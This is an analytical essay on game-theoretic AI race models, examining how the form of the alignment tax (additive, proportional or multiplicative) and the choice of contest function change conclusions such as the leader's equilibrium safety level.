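# Additive, proportional and multiplicative alignment taxes: which conclusions of AI race models depend on the form of the tax

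## What does an AI race model claim, and where does the alignment tax enter it?

An AI race model is a small game-theory model of developers competing to build a powerful AI system first. Each developer can improve its chance of winning by taking less care over safety, but if the winner took too little care, the result may be a disaster that harms everyone, including the losers. AI race models add this shared disaster to earlier economic models of races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists among its forerunners the patent-race models of around 1980, in which firms spend on research and the first to finish gets the patent.

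In an AI race model, each developer has a capability x, its strength in the race before any reduction for safety. It chooses a safety level s, the probability (from 0 to 1) that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Capability and safety together determine its score, and a rule that economists call a contest function determines the winner from the scores. Under the simplest rule, the highest score wins. Under probabilistic rules, a higher score only improves the odds, and a race is more decisive when a small advantage in score adds more to the probability of winning. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a model of states racing for a dangerous military technology, more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

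To predict what the developers will do, the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one per developer, in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. All the developers might prefer an outcome where everyone chooses more safety, even though none would gain by doing so alone. The modeller then changes one parameter, such as the number of developers, and sees which way the equilibrium moves. Economists call that direction a comparative static, and most of a race model's conclusions are comparative statics.

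*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a simple example. Suppose two players can only choose between always developing safely and always developing unsafely, and unsafe development carries a risk p of a disaster that wipes out the unsafe player's winnings. The only equilibrium is for both to develop unsafely when p is below about 0.52, and for both to develop safely when p is above about 0.92. In between, both outcomes are equilibria. These thresholds are specific to the game's payoffs, but real developers might also be less likely to get stuck in mutual unsafe development as it becomes riskier for whoever does it.

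A race model makes conditional claims. Given its payoffs and its rule for winning, more of one thing leads to more or less of another. In *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said he thought the simple race model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and was useful mainly for probing assumptions and prompting richer models. One assumption that particularly needs probing is how much a developer loses in the race by being safe, and what form that loss takes.

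### The alignment tax

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is what a developer gives up in capability, money, time or chance of winning by making its AI safer. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a talk that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano spoke of a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and he described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had published a page titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people across most kinds of mental work.

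The tax can lie anywhere between two extremes, which markovial and Dakara, writing on the Alignment Forum, call "No Tax" and "Max Tax". Under No Tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. Under Max Tax, alignment removes all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to the *alignment tax* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano distinguishes two lines of work for the range in between. One gets developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination between them. The other reduces the tax, for instance by giving a head start to kinds of algorithm that are easier to align.

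Machine-learning researchers soon adopted the phrase "alignment tax" for something they could measure. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) ran the same language models on the same coding tests with and without a prompt that steers them towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, and counted any drop in the score as the tax. This is narrower than Christiano's cost, and narrower still than Yudkowsky's extra years.

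*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who worked on aligning OpenAI's early language models, separates three meanings of the term. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. Benchmarks can measure it, but Leike prefers to express it as extra computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at run time to match the baseline's performance, its tax is T%, so a model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and payments to the people who supply feedback. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess is 5–20% of what it had cost to develop the underlying GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw trained model and having one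 aligned well enough to release. It was about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once the team could reuse its code and data.

The effect of any of these taxes depends on whether the developer has competitors. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a rival. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he grants that the products also differed in other ways. For AI systems that do alignment research, which have no competitors, he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable. A race model is a way to work out how much a tax of a given size matters under competition.

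Race models compress all of this into one quantity. In Bostrom's book, a team's performance depends on its capability and on a "penalty term" for its safety precautions. *Superintelligence 28* points out that if precautions were only a penalty, no team would take any, even without rivals. Safety must also make winning worth more, because a team gains nothing from winning if its AI then causes a catastrophe. The models are interesting because each team has to trade its chance of winning against the value of winning.

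The penalty may also not exist at all. Brundage suggested that safety and capability may support each other if customers reward careful firms, or if AI develops in a way that depends on long cooperation with people. Leike reports a mild version of this, where alignment training sometimes raised benchmark scores, which amounts to a negative tax. If the tax were negative, every developer would want all the safety it could get, and a race model would have little to explain. The models below assume that a developer has already taken the precautions that carry no net penalty, and that further safety carries one.

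### The race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later work keeps returning to. It first appeared as a report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. In the model, each of n teams has a capability x, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, x − s, builds its AI first.

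The winner's safety level, s, then determines the outcome for everyone. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the losers' precautions no longer matter. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is enmity, which the paper lets range from 0 to 1. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. The authors mention that enmity could exceed 1, for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win, but they leave that case aside.

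If the winner has safety s, it expects a payoff of s and each loser expects (1 − e)s. Both payoffs rise with s, so every team would like the winner to be safe. They still compete because the winner's expected payoff is es higher than a loser's.

Because a team's score is x − s, capability and safety share one unit, and full safety lowers the score by as much as losing one unit of capability. In the notation of a general additive tax, x − τs, the paper sets the tax rate τ to 1. The maximum capability µ therefore measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. With µ = 0.1, the weakest team without precautions beats the strongest team with full precautions. With µ = 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains only a tenth of the range of capabilities, which is not enough to change the order of most pairs of teams.

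The model would apply equally well to any technology where the first mover dominates and a disaster spares nobody. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, readers asked whether anything in the model was special to AI, and one thought it looked quite like the race for nuclear weapons. The reply was that AI fits more naturally because a safe winner takes everything and an unsafe one ruins everyone, whereas coming second in a nuclear race is not so bad, and it is unclear what safety the nuclear racers would have been skimping on.

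### When every team knows every capability

The paper solves the race separately under three assumptions about what the teams know. The easiest to follow is that every team knows every team's capability. The strongest team is the leader, the second strongest is the laggard, and Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the laggard.

Suppose the leader has chosen safety s. If the laggard wants to win, its score must be higher, and since it starts Δ behind it must make up the whole of Δ by taking fewer precautions than the leader. Its safety has to lie just below s − Δ. Winning that way gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. So the laggard undercuts only if

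s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which rearranges to es > Δ, or s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e and no further without provoking the laggard. It has no reason to stop short of that, since it wins in any case and its payoff grows with s. In equilibrium the leader wins with safety

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

Teams further back than the laggard do not change the answer, because each would have to give up still more safety to overtake.

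With a lead of Δ = 0.25 and enmity of e = 0.5, the formula gives s = 0.5, an even chance of disaster. If the leader chose s = 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.35. That beats the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 it would get by conceding, so it would undercut, and the leader's payoff would fall to about 0.17. If the leader chose s = 0.4, the laggard would have to go below 0.15 to win, while conceding would give it 0.20. It would concede, but the leader would have given up more safety than it needed to. At s = 0.5, winning and conceding both give the laggard 0.25, and neither team can improve its position.

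A short check shows that Δ/e is the highest of several Nash equilibria, which the paper does not mention. If the laggard in the example had set its safety at 0.1, the leader's best reply would be 0.35, and the laggard would gain nothing by changing its choice because it loses anyway. But 0.1 is weakly dominated by 0.25, which never does worse, whatever the leader does, and sometimes does better. For example, if the leader made a mistake and lost, a laggard at 0.1 would win when it would have done better to lose. Ruling out weakly dominated choices leaves Δ/e as the only equilibrium.

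Capabilities are random, so the lead is too, and the overall risk of disaster is an average over possible leads. With n teams the average lead is µ/(n + 1). When µ is no larger than enmity, e, the paper's formula for the average risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The paper has a companion formula for larger µ. For two teams, it gives about 42% both when µ = 1 and e = 0.5 and when µ = 2 and e = 1, because µ and e affect the risk only through their ratio.

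### What the paper concludes

Those four percentages reflect three of the paper's main results. First, the risk falls as µ grows, meaning that capability matters more relative to corner-cutting. This holds whatever the teams know about capabilities, and when µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is one where teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done about µ, except to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little return. Second, the risk falls as enmity falls, in every case they consider. They see more room to reduce enmity, by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Third, adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are public or when nobody knows any capability, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high enough.

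The result that drew attention is that danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The abstract states this without reservation, but the body of the paper qualifies it. Complete ignorance is always the safest case, while whether private or full public knowledge is more dangerous depends on µ and e. With little enmity and a small µ, full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. The formula s = Δ/e also implies that the leader can be safer the further ahead it is, though the paper doesn't list this among its conclusions.

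One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that each team in the model picks its safety level once and keeps it, whereas a real laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that its current work was dangerous. Some newer models address this objection by changing what the players choose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms set their speed of development at every moment, from a full stop to full speed, and the danger grows with the distance between the best AI and a rising safety threshold. Safety takes time in this model, much as in Leike's third tax, and nothing is subtracted from a score. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which credits Armstrong and colleagues with the first formal account of the race to the bottom, has two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause to maximise safety.

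The subtraction has had less scrutiny. The paper introduces x − s in half a sentence and gives no argument for it. A footnote lists possible refinements, such as fuzzy information, unequal enmities or a race that unfolds over time, but not another way for safety to enter the score. Yet the derivation relies heavily on the subtraction. Because of it, the laggard must give up exactly Δ of safety to draw level, however strong the teams are and however careful the leader is. If the tax instead took a share of each team's capability, or directly cut its probability of winning, the laggard would have to give up a different amount of safety to overtake. The results on the leader's advantage, enmity, capability, information and the number of teams all come from the additive version, as does anything one might infer from it about lowering the tax, so any of these conclusions may depend on the tax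 being additive.

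## What are the three forms of the tax, and when do two of them coincide?

Suppose a leading developer has capability 4 and a laggard has capability 2, and both take full precautions, so s = 1. An additive tax subtracts the same amount from both. If its rate τ is 1, the leader's score falls from 4 to 3 and the laggard's from 2 to 1. A proportional tax removes the same share from both. If its rate is 0.25, the leader's score falls to 3, but the laggard's falls only to 1.5. Both taxes lower the leader's score by 1, but the additive tax lowers the laggard's score by twice as much as the proportional tax does.

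In general, a developer with capability x has a score of x − τs under the additive tax and x(1 − τs) under the proportional tax. An additive rate is an amount of capability and a proportional rate is a share of it, so comparing the two requires knowing the developer's capability. An additive tax of 1 and a proportional tax of 0.25 are equal for a developer with capability 4. The additive tax is larger for weaker developers and smaller for stronger ones.

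The two taxes also change the lead in different ways. Before any tax, the leader is 2 units ahead and twice as strong. The additive tax keeps the gap at 2 but raises the ratio to 3, while the proportional tax keeps the ratio at 2 but shrinks the gap to 1.5. So whether mutual caution helps or hurts the leader depends on whether the gap or the ratio decides the race.

A multiplicative tax leaves the scores unchanged and scales down the probability of winning. Suppose that without precautions the leader would win with probability 2/3 and the laggard with probability 1/3. At τ = 0.25, full safety reduces these to 1/2 and 1/4. They now add up to 3/4, so the model must also specify what happens with the remaining probability of 1/4.

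For example, a set of safety tests that occupies fifty researchers, however large the laboratory, would be an additive tax. A monitoring system that always uses a tenth of the developer's computation would be a proportional tax. An outside review with a one-in-four chance of ending any project, however strong, would be a multiplicative tax.

### From scores to probabilities

Where luck plays a part in a race, economists mostly turn scores into probabilities with one of two contest functions. Both set the leader's odds, meaning its probability of winning divided by the laggard's. In a ratio contest,

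odds = (leader's score / laggard's score)^m,

and in a difference contest,

odds = exp(m × (leader's score − laggard's score)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the contest. In both the ratio contest and the difference contest, all teams are equally likely to win at m = 0, and the highest score becomes certain to win as m grows without limit. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* uses the difference contest, and its equilibrium approaches the Δ/e of Armstrong and colleagues as m grows. With m = 1 and scores of 4 and 2, the leader wins a ratio contest with probability 67% and a difference contest with probability 88%.

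The values of m in a difference contest and a ratio contest are not comparable, because in a difference contest m depends on the unit of capability. If the unit is halved, every score doubles, and m has to halve to keep the same odds. In a ratio contest the unit cancels, so m does not change.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, studied contests such as wars, lawsuits and lobbying, where each side spends resources to win a prize. He pointed out that economists had been using the ratio contest and ignoring the difference contest, although the two can lead to opposite conclusions. In a ratio contest, a side that spends nothing is certain to lose if its opponent spends anything, but in a difference contest it still has some chance of winning. With m = 0.02, for example, it wins about 12% of the time against an opponent that spends 100.

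This changes whether peace is possible. If neither side spends anything in a ratio contest, the smallest outlay raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so someone always starts to fight. In a difference contest, the same outlay barely changes the odds. In Hirshleifer's example, with a prize worth 100 and m = 0.04, both sides spending nothing is an equilibrium in which each expects 50. One-sided surrender is also possible. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, at the same m, the first spends about 66 and wins 93% of the time, while the second spends nothing and wins the other 7%. Neither outcome can be an equilibrium of a ratio contest.

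He also found that against an opponent who spends 100, extra effort has the greatest return at about 79 in a ratio contest with m = 3. In a difference contest, the return is greatest at exactly 100, where the sides are equal. He thought this fitted military experience better, because moving from slightly weaker to slightly stronger brings an enormous gain. In his view, the ratio contest suits a uniform battlefield with full information and no fatigue, and the difference contest suits wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

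It isn't obvious whether a ratio contest or a difference contest better describes AI development. In a ratio contest, an organisation with no capability cannot win, which is sensible. But an additive tax only makes sense in a ratio contest for developers whose capability exceeds the tax. With a tax of 1, a developer with capability 1 has a score of 0 and no chance of winning, and a weaker developer has a negative score, for which the ratio formula is meaningless. A difference contest can handle negative scores.

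### What each contest ignores

Another way to choose between contest functions is to ask which changes in effort should leave the probabilities of winning unchanged. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives the ratio and difference contests from axioms of this kind. The key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that who wins between two contestants depends only on their own efforts. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) gives the further property that separates the two contests. The ratio contest follows if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number never changes the probabilities, and the difference contest follows if adding the same number to everyone's effort never changes them.

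A tax that applies in full to every competitor therefore cancels out when its form matches that of the contest. The table gives the leader's probability of winning in the example with capabilities 4 and 2 and m = 1.

| | Ratio contest | Difference contest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither takes precautions | 67% | 88% |
| Both fully safe, additive tax of 1 | 75% | 88% |
| Both fully safe, proportional tax of 0.25 | 67% | 82% |

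If both developers are fully safe, a proportional tax in a ratio contest and an additive tax in a difference contest don't change the leader's chance of winning. An additive tax in a ratio contest raises it, and a proportional tax in a difference contest lowers it. In these models, the choice of tax and contest formulas therefore determines whether a safety rule that binds everyone helps the leader, hurts it or makes no difference.

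The choice also reflects an assumption about luck. Jia and colleagues explain that the difference contest arises if each contestant's performance is its effort plus a random term, and the ratio contest if it is effort times a random term, provided that the random terms follow particular distributions. Ewerhart and Sun write in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that theorists of conflict often assume multiplicative luck, but that additive luck may be equally plausible, depending on the application. In AI, a lucky trick that makes all of a developer's computation 20% more productive is multiplicative, because it is worth more to a developer with more computation. A lucky discovery that gives any developer the same new ability would be additive. Both kinds of luck probably occur, but each function allows for only one.

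### Head starts and handicaps

Contest theorists have studied the additive and proportional forms for years, as head starts and handicaps. *Favoritism in asymmetric contests* (Kirkegaard, 2012) uses "head start" for a bonus that the organiser adds to a contestant's score and "handicap" for a fixed percentage reduction in the score. The University of Michigan once gave minority applicants to its undergraduate programme a head start of 20 points out of 150.

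An additive tax gives a head start to developers that skip precautions. The score x − τs equals (x − τ) + τ(1 − s), which is the score of a fully safe developer plus a bonus for every precaution left out. A proportional tax is a handicap that a developer accepts by being careful. In ordinary contests an organiser assigns head starts and handicaps, but here each developer chooses its own.

Whether head starts or bid weights work better can depend on the contest function. Franke, Leininger and Waser's *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* asks how an organiser who wants contestants to bid as much as possible should favour some of them. Head starts are more effective than multiplying bids by weights in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid and the highest bid wins, but less effective in a lottery contest, which is a ratio contest with m = 1. The paper is about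 an organiser's revenue rather than AI safety, but conclusions about the tax probably depend on the contest function too.

Head starts also break the property that justifies the ratio contest, which is that multiplying all efforts by the same number leaves the odds unchanged. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, gives an example with three contestants whose efforts are 2, 1 and 0, each with a head start of 1. In a ratio contest with m = 1, the strongest contestant wins with probability 3/6, which rises to 5/9 if everyone doubles their effort. Yu keeps the head starts by requiring only that the effect of effort on rivals' chances be independent of scale, which exempts the part of the score that comes without effort.

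The same happens with an additive tax in a ratio contest. With capabilities of 4 and 2 and a tax of 1, the leader's chance was 75% when both were fully safe. If both capabilities double to 8 and 4, the scores are 7 and 3 and its chance falls to 70%. A modeller can still use this combination, but can't defend the ratio contest with Skaperdas's axiom and needs something like Yu's weaker one.

### When a proportional tax is an additive tax

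The two matching pairs in the table above turn out to be nearly the same model. Jia and colleagues note in general that the ratio and difference contests are equivalent up to a logarithm. To see what this implies for the tax, start with a proportional tax in a ratio contest, where developer 1's odds against developer 2 are

[x₁(1 − τs₁) / (x₂(1 − τs₂))]^m.

Any positive number equals the exponential of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the odds also equal

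exp(m × [(ln x₁ − t₁) − (ln x₂ − t₂)]), where t = −ln(1 − τs).

A ratio contest with a proportional tax is equivalent to a difference contest with an additive tax, where capability is ln x instead of x. The additive tax t doesn't depend on the developer's capability.

The match is not exact, because the deduction t isn't strictly proportional to s. At τ = 0.25, the deduction is 0.134 at half safety and 0.288 at full safety, a little more than twice as much. If safety instead multiplied the score by exp(−τs), the deduction would be exactly τs and the match would be exact. For small taxes the difference hardly matters.

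The form of the tax therefore means little until the modeller specifies the contest function and the scale on which capability is measured. Suppose one modeller measures capability in computation and assumes a proportional tax in a ratio contest, while another measures it in orders of magnitude of computation and assumes an additive tax in a difference contest. Apart from the flaw already noted, they have described the same race, though they may seem to disagree about safety. The first modeller expresses a lead as a ratio ρ, and the second expresses the same lead as a gap Δ, which is the logarithm of ρ.

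Averages over random capabilities are harder to translate by taking logarithms. Armstrong and colleagues draw capabilities uniformly between 0 and µ, and the logarithm of a uniform random number is not uniform. Their formula for the leader's safety at a given lead would still hold after the translation, but their result for the average risk of disaster would not.

### The best choice of safety

With a contest function in place, a developer's best safety level follows from a trade-off that takes the same shape under every form. The derivation below starts from the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues, but they don't state the result. Let P be developer i's probability of winning and let s_j be the safety of its only rival. Developer i's expected payoff is

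P × s_i + (1 − P) × (1 − e)s_j.

Suppose it raises its safety slightly, by an amount d. Its AI is now safer if it wins, which is worth P × d. But its probability of winning falls. The relative win loss is the percentage fall in a developer's own probability of winning per unit of extra safety, so P falls by P × (relative win loss) × d. Each bit of lost probability costs the difference between winning and losing, s_i − (1 − e)s_j. At the best choice the gain equals the cost. P and d appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

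relative win loss = 1 / (s_i − (1 − e)s_j).

The developer should add safety if the relative win loss is smaller than the right-hand side, and cut safety if it is larger. A developer never chooses a safety level below (1 − e)s_j, because below that level it would rather lose than win.

For example, suppose two equally capable developers are in a difference contest with m = 4, an additive tax of 1 and enmity of 1. Each wins half the time, and the relative win loss is 2. The condition gives s = 1/2, and each expects a payoff of 0.25. If one of them lowered s to 0.4, it would win 60% of the time, but its payoff would drop to about 0.24. Raising s to 0.6 would also lower its payoff to about 0.24.

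The four combinations of tax and contest differ only in the relative win loss. In both contests, a small percentage fall in the odds lowers the probability of winning, P, by 1 − P times that percentage, so all four formulas contain the factor 1 − P. Differentiating the logarithm of the odds gives the rest of each formula. The last two columns evaluate it for the leader with capability 4 and the laggard with capability 2, with m = 1, s = 0.5 and the same tax rates as before.

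| Tax and contest | Relative win loss ÷ (1 − P) | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, difference | mτ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Proportional, ratio | mτ/(1 − τs) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Additive, ratio | mτ/(x − τs) | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Proportional, difference | mτx | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Capability x drops out of the first two rows, so developers there differ only through their chances of winning, P. Under an additive tax in a ratio contest, a strong developer loses less from extra safety than a weak one, and the loss grows without limit as a developer's capability falls toward the tax. This resembles Hirshleifer's result that peace can't last in a ratio contest. Under a proportional tax in a difference contest, stronger developers lose more from extra safety.

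In all four cases, the relative win loss rises with a developer's own safety, while the right-hand side of the condition falls. They can therefore cross only once, so each developer has a single best reply to its rival. The right-hand side is never below 1, because s_i − (1 − e)s_j can't exceed 1, so a developer whose relative win loss stays below 1 will always choose full safety. In the example, every entry in the last two columns is at most 1 and stays at most 1 up to full safety, so both developers would choose full safety. A race to the bottom would require a heavier tax or a more decisive race than this.

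The condition applies only if P, the probability of winning, changes smoothly with safety. If the highest score always wins, P jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, and the leader's safety instead follows from the undercutting argument of Armstrong and colleagues.

### Who receives the lost probability?

In a ratio or difference contest, the independence axiom implies that a developer's lost probability goes to its rivals in proportion to their existing chances. A multiplicative tax has no such rule, so the modeller has to add one. In the running example, the leader and the laggard would win with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 without precautions, and a multiplicative tax of 0.25 at full safety takes 1/6 from the leader and 1/12 from the laggard. The three obvious rules divide this total loss of 1/4 as follows.

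| Who receives it | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Nobody | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Both, by rescaling | 67% | 33% | 0% |

If each developer's lost probability of winning goes to its rival, the leader loses 1/6 and gains 1/12. The gap between them narrows when both are cautious, because the leader had more probability to lose. The relative loss in a developer's probability of winning is τQ/P, where Q is its probability of winning before either tax.

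If both projects can fail, the lost probability may instead go to neither. Jia and colleagues discuss contests with a possible draw, which can be treated as a win for an extra contestant called "Nature". They also describe a patent race in which the discount rate, the rate at which a later prize loses value, has a similar place in the formula to Nature's, because delay reduces the prize's value for every firm. Their contests with draws still fit the contest functions above, because a contestant that reduces its effort loses some probability to Nature and some to its rival, whereas under this version of the multiplicative tax all of the lost probability goes to Nature.

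This changes the best choice a great deal. A developer now has to ask how much it values a race that nobody wins, on the scale where disaster is 0 and its own safe win is 1. Call that value v. The relative win loss is τ/(1 − τs), and v takes the place of (1 − e)s_j in the condition. Solving for safety gives

s = 1/(2τ) + v/2, or 1 if that is more than 1.

The formula no longer contains the rival's capability, the rival's safety or enmity. With τ = 0.8, a developer that thinks a world without powerful AI is as bad as a disaster (v = 0) chooses s = 0.625, and one that places it halfway between a disaster and the best outcome (v = 0.5) chooses s = 0.875. Each developer still trades its own success against safety, but there is no race between them. If the lost probability goes to a third developer k instead of to Nature, v is (1 − e)s_k and enmity matters again.

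Rescaling divides each probability by their sum so that they add up to 1. This would be right if the developers kept trying until one of them succeeded. Here it brings 1/2 and 1/4 back to 2/3 and 1/3. If the untaxed probabilities come from a ratio contest with m = 1, they are proportional to x, so after the tax and rescaling they are proportional to x(1 − τs). The proportional tax gives the same probabilities in that contest, so it coincides with the rescaled multiplicative tax. For other values of the decisiveness m, the rescaled probabilities are proportional to x^m(1 − τs). The exponent applies to capability but not to the tax, and the relative win loss is (1 − P)τ/(1 − τs) whatever m is.

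The multiplicative tax therefore differs most from the others when nobody receives the lost probability, which is also when competition matters least.

### The forms in published models

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* subtracts safety investment from performance, as Armstrong and colleagues do, but replaces their rule that the highest score wins. It uses a difference contest of any decisiveness, in which each rival's chance of winning depends on the gap between scores. The paper defends this contest function at some length, arguing that innovation involves luck and that the size of the gap matters. It justifies the subtraction only by stating that investing in safety detracts from performance "in a linear fashion".

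In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer buys computation at a market price and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. Performance is p = B·X_p^β, a power law that reflects experiments on how neural networks improve with computation. Safety is A·X_s^α·p^(−θ) and is not subtracted from anything. It measures the odds, not the probability, that the developer causes no disaster. The developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, which is a ratio contest with m = 1. The exponent θ controls how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe, and Jensen and colleagues treat it as the size of the safety tax.

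Their formulas contain both the additive and the proportional tax as special cases, though the paper doesn't describe them this way. At θ = 0, a given level of safety takes a fixed amount of computation regardless of how much the developer has, which is an additive tax on computation. At θ = α/β, safety depends only on the ratio X_s/X_p, so a given level takes the same share of computation at every scale, which is a proportional tax. Between these values, the computation needed for a given level of safety grows with scale, but less than proportionally. Above α/β, the share also grows. In their model, whether more expensive computation makes identical developers safer also depends on whether θ is above or below α/β. A developer can also buy more computation for safety instead of giving up performance, so part of the tax is money.

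*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as W rounds in which each developer acts either safely or unsafely. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed k. In each round the developers share a benefit b in proportion to their speeds, which is again a ratio contest with m = 1. With b = 4, c = 1 and k = 1.5, an unsafe developer gets 2.4 and its safe rival gets 1.6, or 0.6 after paying for safety. The developer that finishes the last round sooner is certain to win a much larger prize B, which the two split if they finish together. If others discover in any round that a developer is unsafe, it earns nothing from that round.

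In this game, an unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out its own winnings, with probability p_r if it is unsafe throughout. In the main version nobody else is harmed, whereas the disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model is shared. The developers form a population in which each tends to copy others who earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium, and Han and colleagues compute which behaviour prevails in the long run. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move.

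In a short race, where the prize dominates, everyone does better if all are safe than if all are reckless when p_r is above 1 − 1/k. If all are reckless, everyone moves k times faster but keeps their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r, so this is better only if k(1 − p_r) is greater than 1. But copying leads to safety only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3k). With k = 1.5 these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and between them the population ends up unsafe although all would gain from being safe. In a long race the prize is too distant to matter much, and the results depend more on the cost c and the chance of discovery than on speed.

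The speed penalty can be read as a proportional tax of 1 − 1/k, which is a third when k = 1.5, or as a subtraction of k − 1 from an unsafe developer's speed. Both readings work because all the developers are equally capable and each is either safe or unsafe in a given round. The additive and proportional forms give different results only when developers differ in capability or become more capable over time. The game's thresholds are therefore no evidence for either form.

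None of the four models multiplies the probability of winning directly.

| Model | What safety costs | Who wins | Form of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One unit of capability per unit of safety | The highest score | Additive |
| *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* | One unit of capability per unit of safety | Difference contest, any m | Additive |
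| Jensen and colleagues | Computation that could have raised performance | Ratio contest, m = 1 | Additive in computation at θ = 0, proportional at θ = α/β |
| Han and colleagues | Speed, and a cost c per round | Ratio contest, m = 1, for each round's benefit; the fastest for the prize | Additive or proportional, since all are equally capable |

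## Does a larger lead make the leader safer?

In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is Δ/e, so it rises with the lead. Whether it also rises under other taxes depends on the condition for a developer's best choice of safety:

relative win loss = 1 / (s_i − (1 − e)s_j).

Capability does not appear on the right-hand side. If the rival does not change its safety, a larger lead can therefore change the leader's safety only by changing the leader's relative win loss. The leader becomes safer if the lead lowers that loss and less safe if the lead raises it.

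In a ratio or difference contest, when a developer takes extra precautions, the relative loss in its probability of winning, P, contains the factor 1 − P. A lead raises P and shrinks this factor, so the leader loses less by being careful. This effect always favours more safety by the leader. If extra precautions cut a developer's odds by 10%, its probability of winning falls from 50% to 47.4% when it starts at even odds, a relative loss of about 5%. When it starts at odds of nine to one, the probability falls from 90% to 89%, a relative loss of about 1%.

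Other factors can push the opposite way. Under a proportional tax in a difference contest, the relative win loss is mτx(1 − P), and the leader's capability x grows with its lead. The rival will also change its own safety in response to the lead. Finding the overall effect requires solving for both developers' choices together. The worked examples below do this under stated assumptions, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates for real developers.

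### When the highest score always wins

If the highest score always wins, ratio and difference contests are equivalent because only the order of the scores matters. Under an additive tax with rate τ, the argument of Armstrong and colleagues gives the leader a safety of Δ/(τe), capped at 1. They don't consider a proportional tax, but the same undercutting argument works for it.

Let ρ be the leader's capability divided by the laggard's, and let s be the leader's safety. To win, the laggard needs x₂(1 − τs₂) to exceed x₁(1 − τs). Dividing by x₂ and rearranging, its safety must lie below

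ρs − (ρ − 1)/τ.

Winning with a safety just under this level gives the laggard an expected payoff of just under the same amount. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. So the laggard undercuts only if

ρs − (ρ − 1)/τ > (1 − e)s,

and the highest safety that the leader can choose without provoking it is

s = (ρ − 1) / (τ(ρ − 1 + e)), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

Under both taxes, a leader that is further ahead is safer, but the taxes differ in how much safety a given lead adds. The table shows the leader's safety when the laggard has capability 1, with e = 0.5 and τ = 1.

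| Leader's capability | Additive tax | Proportional tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

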